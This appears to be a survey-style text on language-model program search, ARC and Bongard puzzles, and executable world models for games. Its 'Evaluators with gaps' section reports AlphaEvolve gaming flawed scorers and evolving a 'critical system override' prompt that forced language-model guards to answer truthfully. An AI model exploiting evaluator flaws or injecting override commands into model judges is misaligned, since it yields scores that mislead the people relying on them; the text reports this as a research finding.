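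### Evolving programs towards a higher score

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing. A test run can then give each candidate program a score instead of a pass or fail, so a search can improve on partial success. FunSearch, published in 2024, and its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, search over programs in this way.

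Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop. It starts with a few simple programs. An evaluator, which is ordinary code usually written by the user, runs each program and scores it. The system shows some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions, and the evaluator scores those too. The best become the starting points for the next round. The system does not train the language model on the scores, so the model itself stays the same.

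FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language, and can work with only thousands of samples from stronger models.

A computer can look for a mathematical object, such as a network with many links and no triangles, by altering the object directly or by searching over programs that generate it. Searching over programs may favour the best objects, because many of them have a regular structure that a short program can describe, while mediocre ones often don't. For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that themselves search for objects. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model could set off a fast search through millions of objects.

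Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several, and fell short on some. One improvement involved the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In eleven dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

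The evaluator for this problem placed spheres of radius 1 around the central one and added a penalty of 2 − d for each pair whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart. A total of zero means that no spheres overlap. Because computers round numbers, the total may never reach exactly zero, but once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. AlphaEvolve could not lower the best proven upper limit of 868 spheres, because that requires a proof about all arrangements and a search only produces examples.

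Another discovery reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications of single entries. Applying Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49, which, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. Expanding the algebra shows whether such a method works for every pair of matrices, so checking it doesn't depend on a sample of test cases.

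Other researchers soon built on these results. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4x4 matrices used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for them. AlphaEvolve also used a set of 54,265 numbers to raise a bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584 in a problem about how many more differences than sums sets of whole numbers can have. Mathematicians then raised it to 1.173077 with methods closer to the older ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source version of the loop to improve bounds on how many ones a table of zeros and ones can hold while avoiding certain patterns.

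In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned that proof into one that a computer could check. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve explores constructions that a computer can check, and that mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about.

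### Evaluators with gaps

When the evaluator checks the finished object completely, as with the 48 multiplications, it doesn't matter how many candidates the search tried. If the evaluator can miss errors, each additional candidate is another chance for a wrong one to pass. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up rather than solving the problem.

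The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that made a certain integral, the area under a curve, as large as possible relative to the function's size. The evaluator estimated the integral from a limited number of points. The search always ended up with wildly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because the estimate was inaccurate for them. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, a restriction that worked well on similar problems.

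Another flaw came from the researchers' reasoning. They wanted the smallest share of triangles that a network can have for each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points, joined with straight lines, and scored by the area underneath. The true limit rises above the straight lines between some of the points, so the lines pass through combinations of link density and triangle share that no network can have. AlphaEvolve chose points that exploited this and got a smaller area than the true minimum. The researchers noticed because the correct answer was already known, but on an open problem the same score might have looked like a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with ones that a known inequality justifies, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

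The gap can also come from the choice of test cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. An easy method uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 70 for n = 36, while the best uses 45. AlphaEvolve was instructed to find a program that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested candidates only on perfect squares such as 36, and its scores alone decided which programs survived. The resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and unreliable for other sizes.

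Evaluators that contain a language model proved especially easy to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that found which of several doors hid $110 by questioning three guards played by cheap language models. One guard told the truth, one lied, and one was truthful only on a certain subject. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Rewording the questions helped a little. Later versions told the guards to ignore their roles. The last version, which announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guards to tell the truth, earned the full $110 every time.

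## Rules written in Python compared with rules written in English

In the guard puzzle, cheap language models had to follow questions written in English and often misunderstood them. A stronger model follows written instructions more reliably, so researchers can test an English rule almost like a program by having the model apply it to examples and a computer compare the results with the known answers. Researchers have now tried Python and English on the same kinds of puzzle, which shows how much a program's defined behaviour helps when a capable model interprets the English.

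### A puzzle with three small grids

Most of these comparisons use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) explain in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that solvers get two attempts, and a grid with even one wrong cell gets no credit. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its rules take more steps and depend more on context.

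Here is a made-up puzzle, far smaller than the real ones, in which 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

```
Example 1           Example 2           New input
0 2 0     0 2 0     5 0 0     5 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 2 0     0 0 0  →  5 0 0     0 0 7  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     5 0 0     0 0 0
```

In English, the rule might be "let every coloured cell drip down to the bottom". In Python it might be:

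```python
def transform(grid):
    new = [row[:] for row in grid]
    for r in range(1, len(new)):
        for c in range(len(new[r])):
            if new[r][c] == 0:
                new[r][c] = new[r - 1][c]
    return new
```

The function copies the grid, works down from the second row, and gives each empty cell the colour of the cell above it. It also makes a drip stop when it meets another colour, a case the English rule leaves unspecified.

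On the new input, the function adds a 7 below the existing one. A function that fills the whole column would also fit both examples, but it would add a 7 above as well. As with Gulwani's telephone-number programs, the examples don't determine which function is right, and real ARC puzzles sometimes have the same ambiguity.

### Stating a rule or predicting the answer

A system can also predict the new output directly, which is called transduction, instead of inferring an explicit rule from the examples and applying it, which is called induction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two by training copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same problems. One copy learned to write a Python function and the other to write the output grid.

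ARC has too few puzzles for this kind of training, so the researchers wrote 100 programs by hand, each of which solved one puzzle and could generate new inputs for it. Language models then recombined these programs into 100,000 new problems. At test time, the induction model wrote 2,048 functions per puzzle and kept those that reproduced every example. The researchers couldn't filter the direct predictions this way, because nobody gives the solver the right output for the new input.

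On 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, induction solved 18.78% and transduction 15.25%. A combined system, which predicted the grid directly only when no function fitted the examples, solved 26.50%. The overlap between the puzzles the two models solved was therefore at most about 7.5% of the total. Chance does not explain why they solved different puzzles, because models of the same type kept solving much the same ones when retrained from other random starting points.

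Programs did better at exact calculation and at puzzles that combine several concepts. On a separate set of puzzles sorted by concept, programs were better at counting, while direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or vertical.

About 9% of the functions that fitted the examples gave a wrong answer on the new input. That is low for two to five examples, probably in large part because the model was trained on plausible puzzle rules. Finding correct programs also took a large search. In a bigger version of the experiment, induction scored 38.00% with 20,000 functions per puzzle, and transduction scored 43.00% with extra training on each puzzle's own examples. Together they scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. With only a few hundred functions, induction scored 14%, while a version of transduction that used less compute scored 32.25%.

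*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report of an annual competition based on the puzzles, describes the same pattern among that year's entrants. The best single-approach systems scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from systems that combined the two approaches.

However, neither of Li and colleagues' models wrote its rule in English. Their experiment shows that predicting an answer can succeed where writing a program fails, but not whether an English rule would have worked.

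### Berman's switch from Python to English

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, has built one system that uses rules written in Python and another that uses rules written in English. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the Python version, from December 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote Python functions, and an interpreter ran them on each puzzle's examples. The system ranked the functions by how many examples they got exactly right, and then by how many individual cells. It showed the best ones to the model for revision, for up to four generations and 500 functions per puzzle. Berman chose functions over finished grids because a computer can check a function by running it on the examples.

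This ranking can discard useful ideas. Suppose thirty functions solve the first two examples and only one solves the third. If the system keeps the top ten, it loses that one. Berman therefore also gave the model mixed groups of functions, with at least one that solved each example where possible, and asked it to combine them.

The system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation behind the competition, Sonnet 3.5 scored 14% without it.

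In September 2025, Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* described a system that kept the evolutionary loop but replaced the Python functions with English instructions. xAI's Grok-4 wrote 30 instructions for each puzzle, then applied each one to the example inputs in separate calls, and the system scored the resulting grids. If no instruction scored perfectly, Grok-4 revised each of the five best and then, if necessary, combined the best into five new ones. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous record was 25%.

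Berman switched to English because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often "too complex to express elegantly in Python". Recognising the right pattern in context would have taken long code that broke easily.

The English system keeps its evidential grounding, since comparison with the known outputs can still show that an instruction is wrong. But it loses computational grounding, because Grok-4 may misapply a good instruction or get the right grid from a bad one by guessing the intended rule. The score therefore depends on both the instruction and how the model interprets it. Testing 40 instructions on a puzzle with three examples also takes 120 model calls, while running 40 Python functions takes almost no computation.

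The jump from 53.6% to 79.6% is weak evidence that English rules work better than Python, because the model changed too. Grok-4 scores 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 on its own. The Python loop added about 40 points to Sonnet 3.5's score and the English loop added about 13 to Grok-4's, though Grok-4 had less room to improve. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that English rules did not work with models weaker than Grok-4, and that the earlier Python systems had not used models trained to reason at length.

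### Python with the same model

A fairer comparison comes from a Python system of the same month that also used Grok-4. Eric Pang, writing as ctpang in *arc_agi*, designed it to reuse what it had learned from one puzzle on the next. It first went through 1,000 training puzzles and stored 538 promising programs in a library. For each new puzzle, it picked two library programs, favouring those that came closest on the examples, and gave them to Grok-4 as a starting point. It needed only ten calls to the model per puzzle.

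| System | Form of the rule | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone | None required | 14% | – |
| Berman, 2024, with Sonnet 3.5 | Python | 53.6% | – |
| Grok-4 alone | None required | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Pang, 2025, with Grok-4 | Python | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Berman, 2025, with Grok-4 | English | 79.6% | 29.4% |

With the same model, Berman's system, which wrote rules in English, outscored Pang's, which wrote them in Python, by 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.4 points on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 lead amounts to about four of the 120 test puzzles. The systems also differed in other ways, since Berman's could try 40 rules per puzzle and Pang's had a library to draw on. Pang's cost $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and Berman's $8.42. The results suggest that Grok-4 accounted for most of Berman's improvement and that the choice between English and Python mattered much less.

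*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a February 2026 loop in which a model explains a puzzle's rule in English and then writes it in Python. Imbue also tried evolving the English rules alone. This brought no significant gain and cost much more, though Imbue gives no scores for the trial. The version with Python raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 34.0% to 61.4%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%.

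Imbue also found that some programs fitted the examples too closely. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One new input has a yellow line that doesn't reach the full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red passes every example but fails on these inputs. The looseness of English helps here, because a rule about "the dividing line" doesn't specify a colour and a reader can apply it unchanged to the yellow line.

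To find Python rules that carry over to new inputs in the same way, Imbue adjusted the score. Correct results on the examples count for 90%, a language model's rating of how well the program suits the new inputs for 7%, and simplicity for 3%. The simplicity score favours short programs with few fixed colours and numbers. The interpreter still checks the results, but which program is chosen now also depends partly on the model's rating.

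### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Both approaches have since come close to solving ARC-AGI-2. Confluence Labs, a start-up, reached 97.9% on the public puzzles by having language models write programs. There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists GPT-5.5, which reasons in a chain of thought, at 85.0% in April 2026. Vahdati and colleagues put the average person's score at 60%, although at least two people solved each puzzle.

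These two scores don't show that programs are better, because scores depend on which set of puzzles is used. The same page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1%, while Imbue measured 88.1% for it on the public set. Familiarity with the puzzles may also have raised scores in both Python and English. ARC Prize (2025) found that a Gemini model used ARC's colour code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned ARC or colours to it, which suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles. The organisers have since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version on which Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to The Decoder.

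Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, had leading models of late 2025 attempt each puzzle up to 29 times: 8 times by reasoning over the grid as text, 10 times from a picture of it, and 11 times by writing code. On the 130 test inputs that received all 29 attempts, code solved 18 that text missed, and text solved 7 that code missed. Code had more attempts and a different mix of models, so the totals don't fairly compare the two methods, but the individual puzzles still show where they differ.

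One puzzle involves finding a small region and enlarging it. Seven of the ten picture attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the code attempts. Another puzzle can be solved by following a boundary cell by cell, and only code attempts solved it.

On some puzzles, almost every attempt failed because the new input contained something that the examples did not. In one puzzle, water flows downwards in the examples, but the new input adds walls that block it. Most attempts ignored the walls. A program that ignores them passes every example, so running it on the examples can't expose the mistake.

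Land's system therefore selected answers by having a model read the reasoning and code from all the attempts. This method solved seven more inputs than choosing the most common answers. For one of them, twelve attempts produced the same wrong grid and eight produced another, and the model picked the single correct attempt. But on 17 other inputs, including the one with the walls, the model passed over a correct answer.

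### Drawings instead of grids

The program receives an ARC grid as a table of numbers. Bongard problems, which the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1970, use drawings. In each problem, six drawings on one side share a property that the six on the other side lack, and the solver must state the difference, such as "elongated shapes" versus "compact shapes".

In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) first tested how well a model applies a known rule when it reasons in words and when it writes Python functions to classify drawings. They gave the model the correct rule in English and five labelled drawings from each side, and asked it to classify the remaining two.

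Programs need numbers that a person would never state. A function can measure how elongated a shape is, but it also needs an exact cut-off between elongated and compact, which is hard to guess. The researchers had the model propose a range, and an automatic search then found the value that best separated the labelled drawings. The combined method used programs when they classified at least 90% of those drawings correctly and otherwise used rules written in English.

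With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the accuracies were:

| Type of problem | Language | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 90.4% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Numbers | 87.8% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Spatial relations | 74.4% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| All problems | 83.5% | 82.1% | 86.5% |

Programs were better than language at judging whether objects are the same and how they are arranged in space, but worse in the other three categories. The result depends on the model's coding ability. With GPT-4o, programs were worse in all five categories.

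The researchers then had the models find the rules themselves. Claude alone solved 44 of 99 problems. It solved 51 when it proposed twelve English rules per problem and the combined method chose among them, compared with 47 for the average person. Some of the gain may come from having twelve rules to choose from. The successful system also used both English and Python throughout, stating each rule in English and checking it in Python or words.

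### Instructions that people write for each other

People can usually follow a rule written in English without seeing any code. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2022) presents LARC, a data set of such rules for 400 ARC puzzles. One participant wrote instructions after seeing a puzzle's examples, and another had to draw the output for a new input using only those instructions. For 354 of the puzzles (88%), someone drew the correct grid from at least one set of instructions.

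That figure shows that English can express the rules of most ARC puzzles, but the people drawing the outputs from English instructions succeeded only about half the time on average. Some of those failures came from bad instructions, and others came from mistakes in following good ones, which a Python interpreter eliminates.

The researchers labelled 532 phrases from successful instructions by function. Many gave steps to carry out, with loops and conditions much like those in code. But phrases labelled "framing", which told readers what to look for, were about as common as the steps, and so were those labelled "validation", which let readers check their work. Writers also often explained the same step again in different words.

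Instructions for the dripping puzzle might read: "You will see a few coloured squares on an empty grid. Each one drips down like paint until it reaches the bottom. At the end, no coloured square should have an empty one below it." The comparison to paint helps a reader picture the movement, and the final check lets a reader who has misunderstood notice the mistake and try again. A Python program can also contain comments and checks, but the interpreter skips the comments, and a failed check normally just stops the program.

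Translating such instructions into code was hard for the software of the time. Acquaviva and colleagues built a small programming language with 103 basic operations and a system that searched for programs in it that would solve the puzzles. The system solved 22 of 183 puzzles when given both the examples and the instructions, but only one when given the instructions alone. It treated each phrase as a step to translate, so phrases that framed the task or described checks caused errors. The researchers also could not be sure that the 103 operations were enough. Systems that write Python are not limited to a fixed list of operations, and current models interpret instructions far better.

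### Which puzzles suit which medium

It is hard to predict from a puzzle's subject whether Python or English will work better. Programs did better than English at counting in Li and colleagues' experiment but worse on the number problems in the Bongard study. An ARC grid already consists of separate cells with exact colours, so a program can group and count them. Many Bongard number problems require the solver to first divide each drawing into parts in a different way, and Langenfeld and colleagues suggest that this step is hard to write as code.

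Programs therefore do best when the input consists of definite items and the rule is a series of exact steps, as in the boundary puzzle. English or direct prediction does better when the task is mostly recognising something, such as a magnified region or a mostly horizontal shape. English may also have an advantage when a rule must apply to a new kind of case, like the yellow dividing line, but there is little evidence for this, since evolving English rules brought Imbue no significant gain.

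Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, offer a theory of this divide. A program that expresses the true rule makes no error at any step, however unfamiliar the input. A trained network only approximates the rule, and its small errors grow on unfamiliar inputs and add up over several steps. Li and colleagues had reported the ARC results two years earlier, so those results are not a fresh test of the theory. The theory also assumes that the program contains the right rule, but a program can easily contain the wrong one, as the program that looks for a red line does.

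The boundary between the two kinds of puzzle can move. For example, fitting a cut-off made "elongated" something a program could measure. Li and colleagues propose going further, with programs whose basic operations are neural networks. A network could then decide which shapes are elongated, and Python could count them. By Rocha and colleagues' reasoning, such a program would still inherit the network's errors, so if the network misjudged one shape, the count would be wrong.

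## Programs that predict or act in an environment

An ARC puzzle supplies all its examples at the start, but a player in an unfamiliar game has to collect them, and every move that tests a guess uses up a turn. The player can write an executable world model, a program that predicts how the game will respond to each action, and correct it whenever a prediction fails. These corrections test the fourth premise of the argument for programs, that people or machines can correct the errors they find.

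### A corridor with a hidden switch

Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The player starts in cell 1 and wins by reaching cell 4. The only actions are left (L) and right (R), and the screen shows only the player's position. Here is a record of ten moves:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | R | R | R | L | L | L | R | R | R | R |
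| Position afterwards | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

After the third move leaves the position unchanged, a player might write a program in which each action changes the position by one and cell 4 is a wall. The program's predictions are correct through the ninth move. On the tenth, it predicts position 3, but the screen shows position 4.

This program needs a variable for something the screen doesn't show. Changing the rule about the wall can't repair it. The picture and the action were the same on moves 3 and 10, but the results differed, so a program that uses only the current picture and action must get one of them wrong. More generally, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) prove in *Tycho* that if two histories end in the same picture but some later sequence of actions would turn out differently, an adequate model must give them different internal states.

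One repair assumes that cell 0 contains a hidden switch that opens a door to cell 4:

```python
def step(position, door_open, action):
    change = 1 if action == "right" else -1
    new = max(0, position + change)
    if new == 4 and not door_open:
        new = position
    return new, door_open or new == 0
```

The function returns the new position and whether the door is now open. Starting from cell 1 with the door closed, it reproduces all ten recorded positions. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can try moves in the function without using up turns in the game. The shortest winning sequence it finds is one move left and four right.

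But the record also fits a game with no switch, in which the door opens on the second push. Replaying the record can't show which game is the real one, though the player can still choose sensibly on a fresh attempt. Going to the switch first takes five moves if the switch exists and six if it doesn't, because the door blocks the fifth move and opens on the sixth. Moving only right takes four moves if the door opens on the second push. If it doesn't, the player must walk back to cell 0 and return, for a total of eleven moves.

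The `max` keeps the player in cell 0 if they move left again, but this is also a guess, because nobody has tried that move.

### Three systems that learn a program from play

A language model can also predict the next state of a game directly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with having the model write code that makes the predictions.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent (a system that chooses actions in a loop) that writes its world model in Python as it plays. The program must fit the record of past moves and also be optimistic, meaning that it predicts the agent can get a reward. In the corridor, this second requirement would count against the program with the wall, which fits the first nine moves but leaves no way to win. On grid games and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement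 learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. It also needs no calls to the language model while planning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because the Python interpreter runs the world model.

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) describe a system that asks a language model to write a program that predicts each step in an environment. The system starts with a written description of the environment and ten recorded attempts of at most 100 steps each. It tests the program on the recorded steps, then asks the model to add new lines, correct a wrong prediction or fix a crash. They tested the system on 18 environments, from simple control problems to simulated robots. With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs averaged 91% accuracy where the actions were discrete choices, such as left or right, but only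 40% where they were continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. Planning with the programs was ten thousand to a million times faster than asking a language model to predict each step.

Both systems write a single program for the whole environment. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead combined hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". Every small program i gives a probability pᵢ to each possible next value of a feature, such as the player's speed, and has a weight θᵢ fitted to the record. The combined prediction is

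p(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

A program that doesn't cover a feature gives equal probability to all of that feature's values, so it doesn't change the combined prediction. Programs that predict badly get low weights, and the system removes them.

On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World produced over 4,000 lines of code from a demonstration of less than a minute. WorldCoder's program for the game had under 100 lines, let the player fly, and included bullets that don't exist in the game. The PoE-World agent collected the first key, which a standard reinforcement-learning method had not done after 20 million steps, but it lost at Pong by about 12 points. It also relied on separate software that turned each picture into a list of objects and had to be adjusted by hand for each game.

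### Accuracy and usefulness

Dainese and colleagues give each prediction up to one mark, with a third each for the next state, the reward and whether the game has ended. Suppose a record of 100 moves contains one win, and a program gets everything right except that it treats the winning move as an ordinary one. It loses two thirds of a mark and scores 99.3%. A planner that uses this program will never find a way to win, because no sequence of actions in it leads to a reward.

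Missed endings like these often made the programs less useful than their accuracy suggested. Dainese and colleagues measured usefulness on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is what the same planner achieves with the real environment. In a small game about fighting monsters, a program with 71% accuracy scored 0.31 and a perfect one scored 1.00. A program from their version of WorldCoder had 64% accuracy and scored −0.06, no better than random play.

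Predictions can also become more useful for planning with little change in accuracy. Piriyakulkij and colleagues added rules that excluded physically impossible scenes from PoE-World's predictions for Montezuma's Revenge. The share of next frames it predicted correctly rose only from 30% to 31%, but the planner succeeded in five of nine attempts instead of two. The researchers suspect that the rules made bad predictions just good enough to plan with. Some of the improvement could be luck, since there were only nine attempts with the rules and nine without.

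### Four ways of using a model in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a larger test of the same skills. Its 25 public games have 183 levels in total, and each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player is not told the rules or the goal. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an agent completes it in *a* actions, the agent scores 100 × (*h*/*a*)², up to 115. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25. Later levels count for more towards the game's score, which is capped at 100.

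Lehmann and colleagues built Tycho, an agent that can keep a world model in Python for each game. The world model must set up a starting state, apply an action, draw the resulting grid, and classify the state as ongoing, won or lost. It can leave cells blank if it has no basis for predicting them. One language model, the actor, chooses every move and can search an exact record of earlier moves.

In July 2026 the researchers compared four policies, all with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, the actor had no world model. In the second, it could write and edit one itself. In the third, it could request a model or a repair from a separate builder agent. In the fourth, the software called the builder at each new level, after each death, and whenever a check found an error in the model.

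| Policy | Score | Levels completed | Calls to the builder | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 79.07 | 157 | – | $5,660 |
| Actor's own model | 85.36 | 162 | 0 | $7,270 |
| Model built on request | 88.49 | 166 | 147 | $5,780 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 1,192 | $8,030 |

Each policy had only one run. To see how far the results depended on the mix of games, Lehmann and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 25 games and recalculated the differences. Of the five differences they report, only the 9.42-point lead of the model built on request over no model has a 95% interval that excludes zero (3.97 to 15.76). The interval for the lead of the actor's own model over no model barely includes zero (−0.67 to 13.15). The interval for the model built on request against automatic repair runs from −6.73 to 16.44, so the ranking of those two could easily change with other games.

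An agent's score can change a lot when it plays the same games again, and resampling games can't measure that variation. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 played the 25 games five times. Single runs averaged 41.2, while keeping the best of the five attempts at each game gave 60.1.

A good model can help in individual games. In cd82, where the player paints a target pattern, the model built on request reproduced all 38 graded moves from earlier levels. It then found a 13-action plan for the next level, which the actor used to complete that level on the first attempt.

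A model can also help when a search of it finds no plan. GPT-5.6 Sol played one level of ka59 with the same policy, using a model in which every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 reachable states found no win, which suggested that this rule was wrong. The agent then tried the rule that a piston extends away from the surface that holds it. The first move of the new plan confirmed this rule, and the agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

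### Better predictions and a lower score

Automatic repair produced much more accurate models than building them on request. Lehmann and colleagues ran the current model before each move and compared its prediction with the next grid. Among moves for which the model could run, the prediction was right 88.1% of the time under automatic repair and 16.2% with a model built on request. The model could run for 52.0% of actions under automatic repair and 83.5% on request. Multiplying these figures suggests that a correct prediction was available for roughly 46% of actions under automatic repair and 14% on request.

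The test is also very strict. A prediction fails if any cell the model filled in is wrong, even one in a move counter at the edge of the screen. A model could therefore fail almost every time and still correctly show where the player will end up. In one level of tu93, a model left the move counter blank, predicted everything else, and found a 13-action route that worked.

Accurate predictions about movement also don't reveal the goal. In sk48, the builder wrote a simulator that reproduced the observed movements of a gripper and coloured blocks, but the agent had never seen a win. It guessed several goals from pictures on the screen, found long plans to reach them, and carried out those plans, but had not completed a level after 314 actions and 13 calls to the builder.

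But that failure happened with a model built on request, and automatic repair completed all eight levels of the same game. Automatic repair was also better at predicting when a move would complete a level (77.7% versus 20.0%), so a failure to identify goals is unlikely to explain its lower overall score.

The number of language-model calls used for repairs is a more likely cause. Repairing every mismatch uses calls even when the mismatch doesn't affect the next move. Automatic repair made 44,400 calls, compared with 24,100 for the policy that built models on request. Every unfinished game ended because the agent reached a limit, and five of the games under automatic repair reached the limit on model calls. On the levels it completed, automatic repair used 57% of the human baseline's actions, slightly less than the 60% for models built on request, so it seems to have played well until it reached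 a limit.

Lehmann and colleagues did not isolate the causes, and with only one run each, the gap in scores may be partly luck. It is safer to conclude that prediction improved greatly without a matching improvement in play.

Two newer language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both scored 100 and completed all 183 levels using the policy that builds models on request. GPT-5.6 Sol took 7,766 actions and Opus 5 took 6,641, compared with a total of 17,135 for the human baselines. The final world models reproduced every graded move on 182 levels with GPT-5.6 Sol but on only 150 with Opus 5, even though Opus 5 needed fewer actions. Neither language model was also tested without a world model, so these scores don't show how much the programs contributed.

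### Playing without a required model

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, had earlier built an agent that had to write a Python model, check it against the record, simplify it and plan with it. The agent scored 58.12 with GPT-5.5 (*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, 2026). In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov then added the requirements one at a time. The first version only had to describe the game in prose. The second also had to keep an executable model, the third was regularly prompted to simplify it, and the fourth also got a fixed template and programs that replayed the whole record and reported mismatches.

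| Language model and reasoning effort | Prose | Executable model | With simplification | With simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring an executable model lowered the score in three of the four rows. The version with checks scored highest every time, sometimes narrowly, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many resources as the prose version. Using a stronger language model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing the version.

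GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern. At maximum effort, the version with checks scored 98.77 and the prose version 95.97, and both completed every level. However, all the versions could run Python, including the prose version, so Rodionov's experiment tests the value of keeping a complete model in code. An agent that writes small scripts when it needs them may already get much of the benefit. Each version played each game only once per setting.

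Checking against the record ranked first in Rodionov's study, while automatic repair ranked third of four in Tycho's. Different limits on the agents may explain part of this difference. Rodionov capped the number of actions per level but did not limit use of the language model, whereas Tycho's agents could run out of calls. Rodionov's agent also decided when to run the checks and how to respond to a mismatch.

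Fox and colleagues' system, PRO-LONG, saves every action and the resulting grid in a log that the agent can search with Python. It doesn't require a world model. Lehmann and colleagues calculated from the published scorecards that its first attempts averaged 94.71 with Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game. With GPT-5.5 and up to 500 actions, the same agent scored 24.0 without the log and 41.2 with it.

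PRO-LONG's agents sometimes write world models anyway. In the game m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, the agent wrote functions that predicted each move, added a variable for a switch when a later level needed one, and searched for routes of more than 50 actions. With GPT-5.5 it scored 100 on this game in all five runs, while the version without the log averaged 34.2. But deleting every saved file except the log after each turn lowered the average score across the 25 games only from 41.2 to 40.7, so the agent evidently did not need to keep a model between turns as long as it could reread the log.

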